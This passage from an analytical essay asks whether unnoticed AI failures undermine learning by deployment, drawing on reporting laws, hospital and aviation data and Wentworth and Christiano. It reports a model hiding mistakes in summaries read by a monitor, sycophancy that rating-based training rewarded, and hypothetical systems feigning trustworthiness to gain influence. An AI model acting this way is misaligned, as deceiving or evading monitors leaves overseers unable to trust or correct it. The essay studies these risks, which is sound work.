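Bello and colleagues' method addresses attribution. Many police files contain crashes that involved an animal but weren't recorded that way. The researchers trained software on 4.9 million crash records from four US states, after removing the fields that showed whether an animal was involved, and used it to estimate the share of crashes involving animals. Within a state, its estimates came within 0.1 percentage points of the known share, but its probabilities became unreliable when they applied it to another state. Consumer agencies and insurers may hold similar files of complaints in which nobody noted that an AI system had made the decision. The method would need reliably labeled complaints for training, and it couldn't find harm that nobody had complained about.

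### Learning from reports and estimating rates

Defenders of iterative deployment can object that aviation and medicine improved safety for decades with incomplete reports. The objection is partly right. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign gives the airport enough information to replace it, even if nobody knows how many other pilots misread it. Hospital administrators told the inspector general that their systems couldn't show how often harm occurred, but that they valued the reports because staff who had been present could describe what went wrong.

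Estimating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure and a count of failures that is nearly complete or has known gaps. Aviation has both for its worst failures, because fatal airliner crashes almost never go unrecorded and airlines count their flights. Investigators can therefore check whether flying is getting safer without relying on voluntary reports. Most uses of AI have no comparable independent measure.

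In medicine, the evidence for improvement is also weaker than the objection assumes. The inspector general found that 27 per cent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25 per cent in October 2018. That difference could easily be due to chance, since each sample had under 800 patients. The rate of harm barely changed even though hospitals appear to have captured a much larger share of harmful events in 2018. Classen and colleagues also cite a study of North Carolina hospitals in which the rate of harm stayed high despite notable efforts to reduce it. Better reporting may still have prevented particular injuries, or kept the rate from rising.

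Incomplete reports can also misdirect learning, as the administrators feared when they compared falls with blood clots. Reports help an organisation learn about the kinds of failure people report, but it has to search for other kinds in some other way.

### What the AI reporting laws require

Several laws now require AI companies to report some failures to a government, but Mengesha and colleagues describe these laws as narrow and fragmented. The EU AI Act sets one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a few developers of frontier models.

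| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | A serious incident | No duty to publish reports | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers only | A serious incident | No duty to publish reports | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and some losses of control | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
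| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | No duty to publish reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The postponement comes from an amending law that took effect in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moves the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duty to report incidents applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so in practice it is presumably delayed too.

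Sources disagree about how many other places have such laws. Mengesha and colleagues found none as of May 2026. In the conference version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) also count South Korea and China, where a 2023 regulation requires companies to report illegal content to the government.

These duties mainly affect the disclosure filter, and only between companies and officials. A regulator could learn of many more failures without any entering the public record. Reports under the EU law go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine them. An apparent correction rate calculated from public sources would change little.

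The EU law does more about detection. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor how their products perform after release, and signatories to the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to do the same, using internal and external sources. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither document specifies how to analyse the data. A company could therefore comply even if its search were as incomplete as Anthropic's first look-back review. Harm that nobody connects with an AI system also remains unreported.

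### Failures below the severity thresholds

SB 53 sets a very high threshold for harm. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

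Under that definition, the four Claude break-ins would probably not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the models weren't deceiving Anthropic. Most of the diffuse failures described earlier, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and the three faults that worsened Claude's answers, probably wouldn't have required one either. A harm spread over millions of conversations is unlikely to meet any threshold that counts victims in a single incident.

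The EU definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes one death, serious harm to a person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged could qualify, and so could a biased scoring system, once someone had detected the bias. Mengesha and colleagues still object that the definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious. It would normally exclude a slightly worse answer given to millions of people.

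Reporting thresholds are useful because officials can't investigate every bad answer from a chatbot, but they also affect which failures get reported. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* found that 74.4 per cent of German reports from 2000 to 2019 concerned reactions classed as serious. Companies had to report serious reactions within 15 days throughout that period, but a regular duty to report the others began only in 2017. A government file of AI incidents will similarly be full of severe cases, so it won't be a reliable guide to how common they are among all failures.

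A legal duty also doesn't guarantee a report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 events from October 2018 that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, but hospitals had reported only five. State rules applied to eight, and hospitals had reported one of those. The other seven included two that contributed to deaths and two that caused permanent harm. Some staff had wrongly concluded that an event didn't meet the criteria, and others couldn't establish whether anyone had reported it. Vague criteria and poor record-keeping were enough to cause gaps, though deliberate concealment may also have played a part.

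Even conspicuous harm can go unreported to the government. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of falls that caused a major injury and sent a resident to hospital. AI laws will probably need the same kind of independent check before anyone can assume developers report most of the incidents they should.

### Confidential and voluntary reports

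Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system usually has to choose between learning and accountability. People are less willing to describe their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The leading example of a system built for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other aviation workers report voluntarily. The US aviation regulator has NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the system. NASA can guarantee reporters anonymity, and they also receive some legal protection.

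Such a system could bring in failures that the AI laws leave out, including near misses and faults too minor to meet a threshold. An engineer at an AI company might confidentially describe a monitoring gap that the company would never publish. But the system depends on someone noticing the failure, and it cannot force a company to act. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems, as in aviation, with mandatory reports for serious harm and voluntary ones for learning.

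They also recommend collecting reports from more kinds of people. California's law gives the public a channel for reports, but some AI developers have no form for users to report harm, and existing forms don't always ask what happened. A better form would be an easy improvement, although users can't report faults they don't recognise.

Hospitals reported five of the 15 captured events that they were required to report, and voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The requirement seems to have raised the reporting rate, though the two groups also contained different kinds of events. The voluntary figure excludes hospitals' confidential reports to patient safety organisations, because federal law protects that information even from the inspector general's count. Confidentiality may persuade people to report more failures, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to measure how many go unreported.

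## What missing failures imply for learning by deployment

Developers can usually correct only the faults that somebody notices. If they keep correcting those, a growing share of the faults that remain will be hard to notice. A system that has been corrected many times could therefore have remaining problems that are mostly hidden.

In an invented example, an AI system starts with 80 visible fault patterns and 20 hidden ones. In each round of deployment, developers remove half of the visible patterns and 5 per cent of the hidden ones, and no new faults appear. In the last column, one in five apparent fixes to a visible fault only hides it.

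| Rounds of correction | Visible faults | Hidden faults, if every fix is real | Hidden faults, if one fix in five only hides the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 19 | 27 |
| 3 | 10 | 17.1 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15.5 | 28.7 |

If every fix is real, five rounds reduce the total from 100 faults to 18, most of them hidden. If some fixes only hide faults, the total still falls to about 31, but hidden faults rise by over 40 per cent. Visible faults fall by 97 per cent in both cases, so a developer who counts only those can't tell the cases apart.

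John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), two essays by AI safety researchers, give reasons to expect hidden faults. Both appeared before ChatGPT and are about the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so they concern far graver failures than most in the record.

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth accepts that this loop works well in most fields, and he thinks it would probably be enough to make AI safe if people could see the problems. He reasons that if AI does kill everyone, the loop will generally have failed, so people who want to prevent that should focus on how it could fail.

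This argument is about where to direct effort. It includes no estimate of how likely the loop is to fail, so it doesn't show that most failures go uncorrected. It also treats the loop as either working or failing, although fields differ in how quickly and accurately they learn of mistakes.

### Failures that nobody notices

Some failures stay hidden because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines someone asking a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The user shares the plans without asking whether people could turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered truthfully if asked. Testing doesn't reveal the danger, because the generator works as advertised.

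Wentworth uses the example of a medieval lord to argue against relying on an AI system to suggest the questions. The lord watches an enemy prepare gunpowder. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the preparation is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge which adviser is right, and testing the powder himself would be dangerous.

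AI developers are often better placed than the lord. OpenAI says it looks for ways to observe dangerous behaviour in secure environments with restricted capabilities, even if nobody has seen that behaviour in real use. But someone still has to think of the behaviour first. Many unnoticed failures need no special insight to recognise, though, and more searching is a good remedy for those. The evidence of the Claude break-ins was in Anthropic's logs for months, and the company found most of it within two days of starting to look.

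### Failures that look like success

Searching helps much less when the measure of success is wrong. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also remove error messages, so the software fails silently. He argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect. It rewards good answers, but also answers whose faults the raters overlook. This can happen even when the raters are careful and the model isn't very capable.

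The agreeable chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiment fit this description, since people rated their answers higher. So does the GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on thumbs-up ratings. But OpenAI later added scores for sycophancy to its training and measured a large reduction in it, so a developer that recognises a bad measure can improve it.

Christiano expects such improvements to work only for a while. In the first part of his essay, he observes that trial and error suits goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens this gap because it can test huge numbers of strategies against whatever people measure. Institutions will therefore direct AI systems towards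 substitutes for what they want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes, and the substitutes will gradually stop tracking the real goals.

People will notice some of these problems and correct the measures. But Christiano argues that the systems will eventually become too complicated for people to reason about, and that correcting them will itself depend on trial and error against some other measure. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

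OpenAI's success in reducing sycophancy is consistent with this prediction, because Christiano expects such corrections early on. It gives the prediction little support, though, since someone who expected such corrections to keep working would have predicted the same thing. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, found this part of the essay confusing and thought it needed more detail if so many people considered it a main source of risk.

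Critics of Christiano can also reply that bad measures tend to produce obviously bad results. The mathematician George Dantzig used his new optimisation method to plan his diet, and the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. Dantzig could see at a glance that the plans were ridiculous, and he didn't have to follow them.

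The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was ridiculous enough for users to notice too. The milder sycophancy before it was harder to notice, and any harm would have built up gradually. A random sample of conversations wouldn't have exposed it if the reviewers had also liked flattering answers. An auditor needs a standard that doesn't depend on the reviewers' preferences, such as the verdicts from a Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used, or evidence of what later happened to the user.

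### Failures that a system conceals

In the second part of his essay, Christiano considers AI systems that behave well in order to gain influence. His argument has four steps:

- Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
- A system that aimed at influence would also score well, because good performance is a good way to obtain influence.
- If people then gave more influence to systems that seemed trustworthy, seeming trustworthy would become the best strategy for such a system.
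- People could suppress these systems only while they had some advantage in knowledge or understanding over them.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. He is somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the intended goals before it became sophisticated enough to benefit from hidden ones. His median expectation was that people would avoid a catastrophe.

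Concealment would make the record less reliable as systems improved. A system that conceals its failures might adapt when engineers add a monitor, whereas a server fault doesn't. Christiano also warns that if people correct small failures promptly, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". A lack of medium-sized failures therefore doesn't show that large ones can't happen, though small faults are still worth correcting.

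The documented examples so far are crude. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wrote instructions to hide mistakes and put those instructions in summaries that a monitor could read. Such cases show that models sometimes conceal failures and that developers can catch them, but the same evidence would not include more skilful concealment.

### How defenders answer

OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms", and doesn't claim that past corrections guarantee future ones. It also concedes that safety is harder to measure than capability. In its later account of the long-running model, it argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also has to monitor the model closely in use and be able to stop it.

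The company also relies on what it calls defence in depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that a failure causes harm only if it gets past all of them.

Stacking safeguards adds little protection if they all miss the same failures, just as searching the same logs repeatedly reveals little more. Hidden failures are the most likely to get past every safeguard, because nobody designed any of the safeguards with them in mind.

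Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", also favour resilience, which distributes defences across society. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call attempts to restrict the spread of AI brittle because such attempts depend on a single chokepoint. Their argument mainly concerns misuse. It applies to hidden faults only where a defence works without anyone knowing the fault, as backups protect data however it was lost.

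*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, makes a more modest claim. It considers an AI system comparable to a thousand very clever people, which researchers monitor closely and which mostly accepts correction. The author agrees that careful iteration from this starting point would probably fail to produce a fully safe system, but argues that no one can know this. The essay puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in capability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about the goal, which leaves a chance of success of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. These are rough guesses, and the calculation assumes the dangers are independent.

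The author compares testing an AI system with testing a pupil's algebra. The pupil might get a correct answer by cheating or by using a shallow rule, but harder questions and closer supervision each give some evidence of understanding. A commenter on the essay objects that people who rely on easily observed signs usually misunderstand how those signs relate to what they care about, and would do better to ignore them. That seems too strong as a general rule, because researchers can check some signs against later results, as OpenAI did when it compared its forecasts of failure rates with the rates after release. The objection is stronger for concealed failures, where there may be no trustworthy later result.

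Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since large organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that people in the twentieth century lacked the means to wipe themselves out easily. This answer works only for the gravest risks. The objection is sound for ordinary chatbot faults, because hidden problems are common in most industries and those industries often improve anyway.

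### Weighting failures by severity

A correction rate that counts every failure equally gives a death the same weight as a clumsy answer. Defenders of learning by deployment can argue that the gravest failures are also the most visible, so a rate weighted by severity would be less biased. In the invented year, for example, developers corrected 90 per cent of the 1,000 conspicuous failures and 20 per cent of the 9,000 diffuse ones. The rates below give the share of total harm that came from the corrected failures.

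| Harm from each conspicuous failure | Harm from each diffuse failure | Apparent rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87% | 27% |
| 100 | 1 | 90% | 84% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 68% | 21% |

When each conspicuous failure does 100 times as much harm as a diffuse one, the record overstates the true rate by only about six points. In the last row, each diffuse failure does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people, so diffuse failures cause nearly all the harm and the record is badly misleading again. Even the apparent rate of 68 per cent assumes that the record shows how many people each failure affected. If it showed only one victim per diffuse failure, the apparent rate would return to 90 per cent.

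Severe failures are not always visible. Police are more likely to learn of a road crash if someone is injured, but hospital staff were no more likely to report severe harm than mild harm. Wentworth accepts that deaths attract attention, but points out that the conditions that make a disaster possible may not. A catastrophe of the kind Christiano describes would become obvious only once it was too late to correct.

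### Waiting for harm to accumulate

Diffuse failures can become conspicuous as their harm adds up. Derek Thompson reports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. On this view, a poor early record does not rule out later correction.

Wentworth's example of leaded petrol shows how long this can take. Engines ran more smoothly with lead, and no short laboratory test would have revealed the effects of decades of exposure across whole populations. But people already knew that lead was poisonous, so the delay came from slowness to act on that knowledge as well as from slow detection.

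Wider deployment leads to earlier discovery of a fault but doesn't reduce the number of people affected first. Suppose each person who encounters a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of prompting a report that leads to its discovery. On average, a million people will encounter the fault before anyone discovers it. That takes nearly three years if 1,000 people encounter it each day, and about a day if a million do. Once the fault is discovered, any delay in fixing it does more harm in the larger deployment.

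Releasing a system to a small group first limits the harm from a fault but may not reveal it. If 10,000 people each encounter a fault once, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of discovering it, the trial has only about a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. At one in 1,000 per person, the trial would almost certainly expose it. Gradual release therefore works well only against faults that people readily notice.

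### Whether trends survive the bias

Defenders can also set aside the absolute number of failures and ask only whether it is falling. If a failure's chance of reaching the record stays the same, the record will show the right trend however incomplete it is. Between two years:

change in recorded failures = change in inclusion probability × change in actual failures

If failures halve between two years while public attention doubles the probability that a failure is recorded, the record shows no improvement. If failures double while more capable systems make each failure a quarter as likely to be noticed, the number of recorded failures falls by half.

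Better searching can also distort the trend in correction rates. In the invented year, suppose developers' habits stay the same but the chance that a diffuse failure enters the record rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent. The record gains 72 diffuse failures, most of them uncorrected, and the apparent correction rate falls from 87 to 77 per cent. A developer that began to search harder would therefore look worse at fixing failures. Auditors could check for such shifts by planting equally difficult faults each year and comparing the share that searchers find.

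### Making the selection claim testable

A critic can appeal to unseen failures whatever the record shows. If searchers find many failures, the critic can say there are many more, and if they find none, the critic can say the failures are well hidden. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar objection to arguments that AI will cause catastrophe. It says that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lacks the evidence its title calls for. It also treats safety improvements from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as a sign that iteration works. The three write for Mechanize, an AI company whose own work has drawn warnings of catastrophe, so they have a stake in the dispute.

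Their charge applies to the bare claim that undiscovered failures always exist. It doesn't apply to the selection hypothesis if that hypothesis includes two predictions. First, searching more logs, or examining them more carefully, should reveal many more low-visibility failure patterns than the record contains. Second, developers should have corrected those patterns less often than conspicuous patterns of the same age.

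The second measurement must count only the patterns that developers had fixed before the auditors reported anything. Developers often fix what an audit finds, so later fixes would include some that the audit caused.

Random audits would count against the hypothesis if they found few patterns that the developer didn't already know about, or if they found many but most already had silent fixes in place. The auditors would first have to show that they could find planted low-visibility faults, so that nobody could blame the search for an inconvenient result.

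Even a small audit could be informative. Suppose a critic predicts that developers have corrected 30 per cent of low-visibility patterns, and a defender predicts 80 per cent. If auditors trace 20 randomly chosen patterns and find that developers corrected 14, that result is about 500 times as likely under the defender's prediction as under the critic's. The searches by Anthropic and OpenAI can't serve as a clean test because their results were public before anyone had committed to predictions.

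The case for iterative deployment also needs to be testable. OpenAI says that the unexpected failures of its long-running model reinforced the value of the approach. But if failures show that deployment teaches useful lessons, and a lack of reported failures shows that a model is safe, no result could count against the approach. A defender could instead predict how many serious faults limited use will reveal before wider release, and how many will appear only afterwards.

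### When a lack of reports is evidence

A lack of reports is evidence against a failure only in proportion to the chance that someone would have reported it. Let q be the probability, before looking at the reports, that a system has a certain fault, and r the probability that the fault would have produced a report by now. If no report has appeared, the probability of the fault becomes:

q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)]

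Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a deployed system has a particular fault, and no one has reported it. If the fault, when present, had a 95 per cent chance of being reported, as might be true of one that makes cars crash, the lack of reports lowers the probability that it exists to about 5 per cent. If the chance of a report was 50 per cent, the probability falls to 33 per cent. If it was 0.2 per cent, the probability remains almost exactly 50 per cent.

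This affects who should bear the burden of proof before a release. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues that the company's statement on safety and alignment tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as reported by Fortune (2025). That standard would be reasonable for dangers that produce clear evidence early, but for faults with a low r, it would allow release whether or not the fault existed.

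OpenAI reported on 20 July 2026 that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. The company was monitoring the model closely, so this is some evidence that the safeguards worked. But it didn't publish what share of such circumventions its monitors catch, and readers need that number to judge how strong the evidence is.

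The formula's result is never higher than q, whatever the value of r. A quiet record may leave the probability of a hidden failure almost unchanged but can't raise it, so a critic who believes hidden failures are common needs other evidence.
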